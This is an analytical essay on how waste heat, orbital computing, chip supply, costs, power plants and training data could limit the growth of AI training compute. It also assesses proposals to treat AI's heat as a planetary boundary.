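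The result depends heavily on link speed. Google's planned links would be 100 times faster, narrowing the gap to about 4-fold for the cube and 18-fold for the flat grid. Using four million tokens per update would narrow the gap by another factor of four, because the satellites would exchange corrections less often. On data volume alone, the cube could then keep up with the ground.

Google plans laser links of 10 terabits per second but has so far reached only 1.6, counting both directions, in a laboratory test. Signals would also have to pass through many satellites, making the total delay 150 to 450 times as long as on the ground. The operators would have to keep tens of thousands of laser beams on target and reroute traffic whenever a satellite failed. Van Berkel considers even ten years optimistic for competitive frontier training in orbit. The startup Starcloud wants to avoid most of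 the laser links by attaching modules of about 40 megawatts to a single large structure, but nobody has assembled anything like that in space.

Radiation also affects training a model differently from running one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Google AI chip in a proton beam and found no permanent failures at 20 times the dose expected over five years. The chip did make undetected errors, at a rate equivalent to about nine a year in orbit. For a chip that answers one query per second, that is one error in more than three million queries. In a training run on 100,000 chips, one would occur about every 36 seconds. Many of these errors would do no harm, but the researchers think their effect on training needs further study.

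So the fourth premise will probably hold for frontier training over the next decade, even if much of the work of running models moves to orbit. That move would leave more of Earth's heat budget for training, but serving users takes only about half of OpenAI's compute. Moving all of that work to space would only roughly double what the company could use for research on Earth.

### Debris and re-entry

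About 17,000 satellites now operate in orbit, so Starmind's million would increase the number roughly sixtyfold. SpaceX's existing satellites each maneuver to avoid other objects 35 to 40 times a year, according to Forethought. At that rate, a million satellites would together make more than one such maneuver every second, and the rate per satellite would presumably rise as orbits filled up.

Forethought notes that SpaceX has recorded no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years and considers the risk to any one satellite modest, but it worries about a chain reaction in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions. Marcy (2026) points out in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* that low orbit already contains more than a million fragments between 1 and 10 centimeters across. A one-kilogram object striking at 10 kilometers per second delivers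 5 × 10^7 joules. A chain reaction could make these orbits unusable for decades.

Marcy also calculates that a 5-gigawatt data center of the kind Starcloud has in mind would need a solar array about 4 kilometers wide, which would look nearly as large as the Moon and shine 100 times brighter than the brightest stars. Starmind's satellites would be far smaller and fainter, though astronomers also fear that their heat would interfere with infrared telescopes.

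Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave particles of aluminum oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tons of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees. If SpaceX replaced a million 2.5-ton satellites every five years, about 500,000 tons would burn up each year. Low orbit therefore has its own environmental limits, which satellites could reach well before they filled the sunny orbits.

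### A run of 10^40 FLOP in space

A one-year run of 10^40 FLOP at the CMOS limit needs 67,000 terawatts. Solar panels in space with 25% efficiency would have to cover about 200 million square kilometers to supply that much power, and panels at the 33% limit for ordinary cells would need 150 million. Both areas are larger than Earth's cross-section, which is 127 million square kilometers.

Such a machine could not stay in low orbit even if there were room for it. It would radiate about 240,000 terawatts, including heat from the panels, of which about 60,000 would reach Earth. That is more than the highest model-based estimate of what would start a runaway greenhouse effect. If the machine were as far away as the Moon, Earth would receive only about 17 terawatts, enough for 0.03 degrees of warming. It would still have to avoid passing between Earth and the Sun, so it might be best placed in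 its own orbit around the Sun.

The equipment would be too heavy to launch from Earth. At 70 kilowatts per ton, it would weigh nearly a trillion tons and take more than six billion Starship flights. Thirty flights a day would take almost 600,000 years, and burning their methane fuel would release as much heat as the one-degree budget allows in 17 years. Builders would need much lighter equipment, or factories that used material from the Moon or asteroids. It might be easier to make chips 110 times as efficient, which would let the training run fit within Earth's heat budget.

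The speed of light would also limit the run. If the panels formed a single disc with the computers spread across it, the disc would be 16,000 kilometers wide. Light would take 53 milliseconds to cross it, so the run could make at most about 600 million updates in a year. The run would train on about 1.8 × 10^20 tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so each update would have to cover 300 billion tokens, compared with a few million in a typical run today.

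### All the Sun's power

The Sun emits 3.86 × 10^26 watts, about 2.2 billion times as much as strikes Earth. If collectors captured all of it without loss for a year, the most training compute it could power would be:

| Efficiency level | Ceiling with all the Sun's output (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Best chips now | 1 × 10^47 |
| CMOS limit | 6 × 10^49 |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvin | 4 × 10^53 |

These figures are nearly 12 orders of magnitude above the ceiling for one degree of warming on Earth. Forethought puts the difference at nine orders because it compares the Sun's output with all the sunlight Earth receives. The rest of the gap exists because waste heat limits computing on Earth to a small fraction of that power.

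Heat would still determine the machine's minimum size. A shell around the Sun at Earth's distance, radiating all of the Sun's power outward, would reach 394 kelvin (121°C), which is too hot for today's chips. To stay at 300 kelvin, it would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun. Light would then take 29 minutes to cross from one side to the other.

A training run spread over the whole shell could therefore make only about 18,000 updates a year. At the CMOS limit, each update would have to process nearly 10^21 tokens, more than 40 times the dataset of the largest run that fits within Earth's one-degree budget. Past some size, adding more text to an update improves it very little, so operators would probably do better to divide the shell among many separate runs.

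A larger shell would be colder, which, unlike refrigeration on Earth, would reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. A shell 100 times as wide would settle at 30 kelvin, and computers at the Landauer limit could perform ten times as many operations with the same sunlight. Light would take two days to cross it, so there would be time for about 180 updates a year.

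## When growth would meet the ceiling, and what would stop it sooner

The heat budget for one degree of warming, 600 terawatts, is six million times the power that Grok 4's training drew. Exponential growth can cover that distance quickly because it multiplies the total by the same factor every year. If a quantity grows at a continuous rate *r*, the time it takes to reach a limit is

**time = ln(limit/start)/r**

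When a quantity grows by a fixed factor each year, *r* is the natural logarithm of that factor, so growth of 5x a year means *r* = 1.61. A limit a million times the starting value is 8.6 years away at that rate, and 92 years away at *r* = 0.15, or roughly 15% a year.

The size of the limit has little effect on the date when growth would reach it. Doubling the limit adds only one doubling time, which is 5.2 months at 5x a year and 4.6 years at 15%. The growth rate matters much more, because halving it doubles the wait.

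### Five limits on energy use

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, applies this formula to the world's energy use. It works out when demand would reach each of five limits:

| Limit | What happens there | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable supply | Demand equals all the sunlight that strikes Earth | 300 | 60 |
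| "Kelvin Limit" | Waste heat raises Earth to the boiling point of water | 330 | 67 |
| Non-renewable supply | The oceans run out of deuterium for fusion | 680 | 150 |
| "Dyson Limit" | Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 1,000 | 200 |
| "Asimov Limit" | Reaching new stars fast enough would take travel faster than light | 1,300 | 240 |

The deuterium limit is on a stock of fuel, so when we would reach it depends on the total energy used up to then. The other limits are on the rate of energy use.

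The last limit is the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so for energy to grow at a rate *r*, the distance must grow at *r*/3. A frontier at distance *X* must therefore move outward at *rX*/3. At 15% growth a year, this exceeds the speed of light once the frontier is more than 20 light-years away.

The paper's most striking result, 67 years to boiling, depends on the unlikely assumption that all human energy use will grow by 15% a year, starting from about 20 terawatts. Nachtrieb and Smith take that rate from data centers, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 50 gigawatts. Total energy use has grown by only about 2% a year since 1964, and faster growth in data centers would not make the energy used by cars and steel mills grow at the same rate.

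Starting from data centers alone adds about 40 years to every date:

| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Years at 15%, starting from all energy use | Years at 15%, starting from data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One degree of warming | 600 | 23 | 63 |
| Runaway greenhouse (Leconte and colleagues' model) | About 13,000 | 43 | 83 |
| All intercepted sunlight | 174,000 | 60 | 100 |
| Boiling point of water | 220,000 | 62 | 102 |

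This table uses Earth's actual surface temperature, which halves the limit but brings the boiling point forward by only five years, from 67 years away to 62.

The paper also simulates AI's energy use growing at 15% a year and all other energy use at 2%. In that simulation, solar panels cover the planet's surface by about 2100 and the deuterium runs out around 2200, decades later than the simple formula suggests. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. Their own figures imply the late 2050s, because demand elsewhere would keep growing too.

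*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, calls 67 years an upper bound because Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached 100°C. The point about temperature is correct, but the post mistakenly assumes that the paper starts from the demand of data centers alone. A calculation that started there would give a later date.

A 15% growth rate is too high for world energy use but too low for AI. The 1.5% share appears to cover all data centers, most of which were not doing AI work in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data center capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts.

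### Extending the training trend

Training compute has grown 5x a year, and the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved 1.4x a year. If runs stay the same length, their power draw must grow 3.6x a year (5/1.4). Starting from Grok 4's 100 megawatts in July 2025, a single run would reach 600 terawatts in late 2037 and use about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Power has actually grown more slowly than that, because longer runs spread the same energy over more time. In a white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI put the historical growth in power at 2.2x a year and forecast 2.2x to 2.9x for the years to 2030. The higher figure allows for the possibility that developers will stop lengthening their runs and add chips instead. The next table extends these rates well beyond 2030:

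| Assumption | Growth in power per year | Date a run reaches 600 terawatts | Compute of that run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5x, efficiency 1.28x | 3.9x | End of 2036 | 5 × 10^34 |
| Compute grows 5x, efficiency 1.4x | 3.6x | Late 2037 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Top of Epoch AI's forecast | 2.9x | Early 2040 | 4 × 10^35 |
| Historical growth in power | 2.2x | Spring 2045 | 2 × 10^36 |

These runs are far below the 9 × 10^37 FLOP that the heat budget would allow at the CMOS limit. On this trend, power would grow much faster than efficiency, so training would reach the heat budget before chips reached that limit.

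These dates are not forecasts, because the trend has to break before late 2037. If it continued until then, a run would draw 30 times as much power as humanity now uses for everything. The largest run a year earlier would have drawn less than 170 terawatts, so builders would have had to add more than 430 terawatts of generation and computing in twelve months.

Nachtrieb and Smith treat the growth rate as a fixed input, but they say growth could slow because of higher energy prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, or a shortage of human-written text.

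### Chips

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Training runs can grow 5x a year only by using a larger share of the world's chips each time.

A training run on the trend would still need only a small share of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, such a run would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. The AI chips then in operation could have performed nearly 3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, about 270 times as much, if they had run as close to their top speed as Grok 4's did. If the compute used in a run grows 5x a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5x, that ratio halves every year. By early 2034, a single year-long run would need every AI chip in the world. If one developer could use at most a quarter of them, the trend would have to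 slow in early 2032.

The world's AI chips would draw only about 2 terawatts in 2034. This assumes that efficiency keeps improving 1.4x a year and that the world's chips now need as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's do, which gives a world total of about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the largest runs when all AI used about 0.3% of the heat budget.

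After that, the largest runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply kept growing 2.5x a year, the power used by AI would grow 1.8x a year and reach 600 terawatts around 2044.

### Money

Training costs are rising 3.5x a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the 246 million chip-hours that Grok 4 used would cost about $500 million. If that growth continued, one run would cost 1% of today's annual world output (around $110 trillion) by late 2031 and all of it by mid-2035. The run that reached 600 terawatts in 2037 would cost about 20 times today's annual world output.

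Epoch AI expects spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and uses most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require industry-wide investment to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. If investment only doubled each year, it would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that the growth in compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

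Spending shows little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic's annualized revenue has also grown, from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

The world economy is far from able to pay for enough data centers to reach the heat budget. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 600 terawatts of data centers would cost about 170 years of present world output.

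If the equipment lasts five years, spending 5% of world output on data centers every year would sustain about 0.9 terawatts of capacity. A year-long training run using all of that power would perform about 4 × 10^34 FLOP with chips at the CMOS limit and losses like those in Grok 4's data center. Spending all of the world's output would sustain only 17 terawatts, or 3% of the heat budget. At anything like today's prices, then, AI can reach the heat budget only if the world economy becomes many times larger. These figures are somewhat low because buildings and power lines last longer than five years, but a twofold or threefold error would not change that conclusion.

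### Power plants

Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but it takes longer to arrange. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, while the H100 chips that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Chips' computing power per dollar has improved faster than their energy efficiency, so a dollar's worth of chips needs more and more power. The study expected power to cost 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so a developer who can afford the chips can probably still afford the power.

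The delays are harder to overcome. Builders can finish gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and connecting a plant to the grid takes about five. A large transformer can take two years to arrive. The United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 a year. Epoch AI thought that supplying AI with more than about 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

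Larger data centers also take longer to build. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data center in 122 days, but Epoch AI gives a typical range of one to three years for very large sites. On the 3.6x trend, the power needed for a training run would grow 13-fold in two years. If construction took that long, companies would have to start building sites 13 times as large as their current ones before they knew whether the next model would earn enough to pay for them.

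### Data

Training data would also run short, although developers may be able to make more. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, model size grows in proportion to the dataset, so compute grows with the square of the amount of data. According to Epoch AI, the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding images, video and audio, and reusing the data several times, might raise the supply to 20 quadrillion tokens in the most favorable case. The run that reached 600 terawatts in late 2037 would need about 800 quadrillion tokens, 40 times that supply.

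Models can generate training data. Epoch AI considered a case in which one model writes text for a new model with ten times its training compute. Letting the older model reason step by step makes its answers about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute, but each answer takes ten times as much compute to produce. Generating the data then takes about as much compute as training the new model on it, so the total roughly doubles.

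With 5x annual growth, a doubling adds a delay of only five months. It is less clear whether the method works for subjects where a computer cannot check the answers. Programs can automatically test code and mathematical proofs but not legal arguments or novels, and models trained on too much of their own output can get worse. A shortage of data could therefore slow progress in some subjects without limiting the size of training runs.

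### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study combined these constraints to estimate the largest training run that would be feasible by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would need about 6 gigawatts, would probably be possible. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Growth of 4x a year from the largest models of 2024 would lead to a run of that size.

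The power forecast now looks too low. The study forecast about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers in the United States by 2030 and estimated that the best-supplied company could use 8 gigawatts for a single run. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that by the spring of 2026 OpenAI alone had secured 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. Much of that capacity is under contract but not yet running, and OpenAI has given up or paused sites in Texas, Britain and Norway. Epoch AI cites other estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The later white paper with EPRI describes more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030 as plausible.

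Chip production could also exceed the study's estimate. Its central estimate was that one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 2.5x a year, it will reach nearly 2 billion by the end of 2030. The study assumed that one run could use about 26% of the world's chips. That share would then be about 500 million, more than the top of the study's range. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, as many as the study expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

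Training runs have grown less than the hardware. The largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP on the study's path. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs would have to grow about 4.4x a year from now on to get from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. That rate is within the historical range.

One reason for the lag is that OpenAI had too few chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, when a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000. Another reason was the shift to post-training. OpenAI still spent more on compute overall. Its research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

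Later forecasts point to a similar scale. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. That is several large power stations' worth of heat, but only 0.0015% of the heat budget.

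### Whether the limits are too distant to matter

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) comes close to the view that physical limits are irrelevant because economic ones apply so much sooner. It examines whether AI that can do most human jobs would make world output grow by 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. An economy can now reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the economy could also add labor by building more AI, and each addition would produce more output to reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu consider growth this fast about as likely as not this century if such AI arrives.

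Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth from AI. Human energy use equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that strikes Earth. They estimate that computers on Earth could perform 10^40 FLOP a year without breaking any fundamental physical law. If simulating one brain takes 10^23 FLOP a year, that would be enough for 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million times the present population.

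The estimate of 10^40 FLOP is reasonable for computers near the Landauer limit. But at the CMOS limit, the same computation would need about 110 times the one-degree heat budget. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out waste heat when they suggest that energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude. Growth of three orders of magnitude would bring energy use to 20,000 terawatts, above the runaway threshold in Leconte and colleagues' model.

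The best reply to Erdil and Besiroglu's argument applies their own growth rate to energy use. If energy use grew 30% a year along with output, it would reach the heat budget of 600 terawatts in 13 years and the runaway threshold in about 25. Even if each unit of output needed 5% less energy every year, energy use would reach the heat budget in 16 years. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation for land, which they think leaves room for a hundredfold expansion. They conclude that this would still permit explosive growth if the shift to full automation took 20 years or less. They make a good case that physical limits would not stop explosive growth from starting, but if it did start, those limits could matter within a generation.

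Fast growth would also remove the economic obstacle. If the world spent 5% of its output on data centers at today's prices, its economy would have to be about 700 times larger for them to use up the heat budget. That would take more than two centuries at 3% annual growth but only 25 years at 30%. The rest of the economy would have used up the heat budget long before then, so the limit would apply to industry as a whole, not just AI.

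Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented for a large economy. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained about 10% during its rapid industrialization and reached about 15% in its best years. They expect AI to help build factories and power stations faster, but they acknowledge that shortages of land, energy or capital could stop growth from accelerating to 30%.

### How growth slows near a limit

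The timing formula assumes that growth continues at full speed until it hits the limit. Real growth usually slows on the way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems, and his treatment of ceilings applies to other kinds of growth as well. The simplest equation for growth with a ceiling *K* is

**increase in A per unit of time = kA − kA²/K**

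When *A* is small, the second term is negligible and growth is exponential at the rate *k*. The percentage growth rate is 0.99*k* at 1% of the ceiling, 0.5*k* at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling.

On this curve, *A* reaches half the ceiling almost exactly when simple exponential growth would have reached all of it. If the power used by AI followed the curve with an initial growth of 1.8x a year, it would go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about seven and a half years. Until shortly before that period, the data would look much like unlimited exponential growth, so past growth is a poor guide to where the ceiling is.

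Ord lists several ceilings that could stop AI's growth before it reaches any fundamental limit. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute. Some kinds of knowledge may be missing from the training data. An AI system may also become too large and complicated to improve further.

He also identifies a limit on speed that he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to use one improvement to produce the next. Suppose faster computers let AI researchers work faster, so that the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only four years. But if every doubling takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and growth becomes exponential, though still fast.

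Anything that involves construction very likely has a minimum generation time. The software around a model can change in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, according to Ord. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to have several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over the research, continue for a while at a faster exponential rate, and then level off.

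The equation also assumes that the brake acts immediately. Economic brakes act almost immediately. When demand for AI chips outran supply in 2026, their rental price rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI. Waste heat would act much more slowly, because the oceans delay the warming by decades. If AI's power use were growing 1.8x a year and builders stopped expanding five years after it passed 600 terawatts, it would reach about 11,000 terawatts, close to the runaway threshold in Leconte and colleagues' model, before most of the warming had occurred.

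## Proposals to limit AI by its heat

Because of this delay, staying within a heat budget would require a rule that limits the heat before most of the warming arrives. People could set such a rule at any level, break it or repeal it, none of which they can do with the physical ceiling.

In 2026 William Zhu and Lei Zhu published two papers on the subject. In the second, they propose treating AI and the heat it releases as a tenth planetary boundary.

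### What a planetary boundary is

The idea comes from *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009). The paper proposed limits on nine processes, including climate change, species loss and freshwater use, to help keep Earth in the stable state in which farming and cities developed.

For Rockström and colleagues, a threshold is a feature of nature, such as the amount of heating beyond which an ice sheet melts. A boundary is a value people choose, at what they consider a safe distance from the danger. Since nobody knows exactly where most thresholds lie, the researchers estimated a zone of uncertainty for each and put the boundary at its lower end. For carbon dioxide the zone ran from 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350. They also set a second boundary for climate change, at 1 watt per square meter of extra heating.

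Humanity had already crossed the climate boundary when it was proposed. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 carbon dioxide had reached 425.6 parts per million and net heating from human activity had reached 3.10 watts per square meter. *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, still lists nine boundaries and finds that people have crossed seven.

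### Four trajectories

Zhu and Zhu's first paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describes the rate at which civilization releases heat with a simple sum:

**total heat = heat without AI − heat that AI saves + heat that AI releases**

AI reduces the heat produced by ships, factories and power grids by running them more efficiently. Zhu and Zhu expect these savings to be much larger than AI's own heat at first. Later, AI would use the savings to expand, and its own heat would exceed them. In their illustration, this happens some time after AI manages three times as much production as people do now, and total heat exceeds what Earth can tolerate when AI manages ten times as much. They offer both numbers as examples, without evidence for either.

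What happens in the long run depends on how society uses the savings:

| Trajectory | Use of the savings | Heat released |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | None, because AI does not take over production | Grows with the economy until ecosystems collapse |
| Centrist | Society reinvests them in AI and growth | Falls, then returns to about today's level |
| Environmentalist | Society keeps a large part of them | Falls and stays below today's level |
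| Accelerationist | AI uses all of them and nearly all the remaining room | Rises almost to Earth's limit |

Zhu and Zhu favor the centrist path, leaning toward the environmentalist one. They reject the accelerationist path because a system running that close to its limit could not survive a surprise such as a large solar flare. They also oppose halting AI because they believe a stagnant civilization would be helpless against pandemics or cosmic impacts. Their second paper is harder to reconcile with a centrist path, because it concludes that there is no middle ground and that AI will either push Earth past its limits sooner or become the best means of preventing that.

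### Whether AI could save more heat than it makes

For particular tasks, AI could probably save more energy than it uses. Zhu and Zhu give the example of routing the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. They estimate that finding the best routes would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, and that poor routes waste tens of thousands of tons of fuel. A ton of fuel oil holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so the saving would be roughly 10,000 times the energy used. They give no source for either figure, but the computing would be worthwhile even if the ratio were a hundred times smaller.

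Zhu and Zhu expect AI's largest energy savings to come from reducing bureaucracy, miscommunication and war, but they don't estimate how much energy these waste, so they don't show how much AI could save across the whole economy. They suggest judging AI by how much waste it eliminates per joule of computing, and give the hypothetical case of one joule that permanently eliminates ten joules of waste elsewhere.

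That ten-to-one rate could not last, because humanity uses only about 20 terawatts in total, and AI drawing 2 terawatts would have eliminated all other energy use. AI would reach 2 terawatts around 2034 if its power grew 1.8x a year, the rate the chip supply would allow. Beyond 20 terawatts, AI could not offset its own heat even by eliminating all current energy use. But 20 terawatts is only about 3% of the heat budget for one degree of warming, so savings could cancel AI's heat only while that heat was too small to matter much.

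Cutting the ships' carbon dioxide emissions would matter more than cutting their waste heat, because greenhouse gases warm Earth far more.

### The 6.5-year countdown

In the second paper, Zhu and Zhu also calculate that Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10^23 joules before it reaches 1.5 degrees of warming, which they treat as the point where ecosystems collapse. Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, and at that rate it would reach 1.5 degrees in just under 6.5 years.

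The second number is Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet absorbs more energy than it radiates. Human activity adds 3.10 watts per square meter of heating. Earth has warmed by 1.37 degrees in response, and it radiates an extra 1.16 watts per square meter for each degree, or about 1.6 in total, which leaves an imbalance of about 1.5. Forster and colleagues report a somewhat lower measured average of 1.12 for 2013 to 2025, with a range of 0.78 to 1.46. Zhu and Zhu's figure works out to 1.36 watts per square meter, which is high but reasonable because the imbalance has been growing.

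Almost none of Earth's energy imbalance comes from the heat released by using energy, although the proposals describe it as an accumulation of human heat to which AI adds. WMO's *Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026), a statement from the United Nations' weather agency, attributes the imbalance to greenhouse gases. Falling air pollution has added to it, because there are fewer aerosols to reflect sunlight.

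An imbalance of 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year is about 690 terawatts. All human energy use is 3% of that, and the world's data centers, at roughly 50 gigawatts in 2024, are 0.007%. If everything else in the countdown were right, eliminating the heat from all human energy use would postpone the end by ten weeks, and eliminating only the heat from data centers would postpone it by four hours. With growth of 1.8x a year, AI would still draw only about 0.8 terawatts when the countdown ended, or 0.1% of the imbalance. The carbon dioxide from gas plants that power data centers is a much better reason for concern.

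Even the 3% figure is too high. A steady source of heat warms the surface slightly, and the warmer surface radiates more heat until the imbalance closes. The heat from present energy use would eventually warm Earth by about 0.035 degrees. Much of that warming has already happened, so most of the heat now escapes to space. *Thermal pollution causes global warming*, an older paper that also attributes part of global warming to waste heat, acknowledges that this heat stops warming the planet once Earth is hot enough to radiate it away. The imbalance from greenhouse gases persists because people keep adding more of them.

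The heat margin is also doubtful, because the same amount of heat doesn't always produce the same rise in temperature. More than 91% of the excess heat goes into the ocean and only about 1% into the air, according to the WMO, and currents can move heat between the surface and the depths for years. At the recent pace of 0.27 degrees per decade, Earth would gain only about 9 × 10^22 joules before warming reached 1.5 degrees, around 2030. So the countdown's date is, if anything, a little late. Greenhouse gases would cause this warming even without AI.

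Zhu and Zhu's claim that ecosystems would collapse at 1.5 degrees has some support. Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*, describe 1.5 degrees as the dividing line between manageable risks and catastrophic, potentially irreversible damage. But in Rockström's terms, 1.5 degrees is a boundary that governments chose in the Paris Agreement, while the countdown treats it as a threshold. The year 2024 averaged about 1.55 degrees without a global collapse, although one hot year is a much weaker test than decades at that level. Strona and Bradshaw's modeling study put a possible collapse of biodiversity at around 6 degrees.

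### Is AI's heat a tenth boundary?

AI's heat seems a poor candidate for a planetary boundary of its own. The nine existing boundaries concern processes in the Earth system, and AI's heat is one more influence on one of those processes, climate change. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues measured climate change partly by the energy imbalance at Earth's surface, which includes waste heat from any source. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) takes the more usual approach and studies data centers as a contributor to pollution, which is already a boundary.

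The proposed measurement is also unworkable. Zhu and Zhu would subtract the waste heat that AI prevents from the waste heat it releases. Rockström and colleagues require a variable with reliable data, but nobody can measure the heat that a world without AI would have released. AI companies would have an incentive to overestimate it.

The argument that heat would limit AI still broadly holds, but only at a far larger scale. Data centers would have to release more than 10,000 times as much heat as they did in 2024 to match Earth's current energy imbalance, and roughly the same amount of heat would warm the planet by one degree. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* points out that more efficient technology cannot remove this limit if energy use keeps growing.

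### What a rule should cap

Most existing proposals address AI's wider environmental effects. More than 100 organizations have signed Green Screen Coalition's statement *Within Bounds* to demand that AI become compatible with planetary boundaries. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026) considers limits on compute itself, by analogy with the carbon budget. If society enforced such limits, some of the computing that companies now plan would be "stranded", like coal that nobody may burn.

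Waste heat escapes to space, so a limit on it has to be a limit on the rate at which people release it. The analogy with carbon budgets doesn't work for heat, because setting a lifetime budget and subtracting emissions from it makes sense only when warming depends on the total ever emitted, as it does for carbon dioxide.

A cap on FLOP per year is a rate, but it controls heat only as long as chips stay the same. The table shows how much power the world's computers would draw at the most that each rule allows:

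| Rule | Best chips now (terawatts) | CMOS limit (terawatts) | Landauer limit (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 × 10^35 FLOP a year | 600 | 1.3 | 0.0002 |
| At most 9 × 10^37 FLOP a year | 280,000 | 600 | 0.09 |
| At most 600 terawatts | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The first rule suits today's chips, but if chips reached the CMOS limit, it would forbid nearly all the computing that the heat budget could support. The second rule suits those future chips but would let today's draw more power than all the sunlight that strikes Earth. Regulators could keep raising the limit, by about 40% a year to match recent progress, but then they would in effect be regulating power. They would also have to decide how many 4-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation.

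A cap on individual training runs would be even worse, because final runs account for little of the world's AI compute. FLOP thresholds make more sense when the concern is what a model can do, as in the European Union's AI Act.

Power is much easier to measure, since every data center already has an electricity meter. But a power cap doesn't account for where the electricity comes from. If nuclear plants supplied 600 terawatts to data centers, the plants and computers together would release about 1,700 terawatts of heat and warm Earth by nearly 3 degrees. The same electricity from desert solar panels would add about 600 terawatts of heat.

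A limit on the heat added per watt of electricity would restrict which power sources could be used, but not the total heat they add. A maximum of one watt of heat, for example, would rule out nuclear power but allow any amount of desert solar. Zhu and Zhu would not count solar power, because they mistakenly consider it thermally safe.

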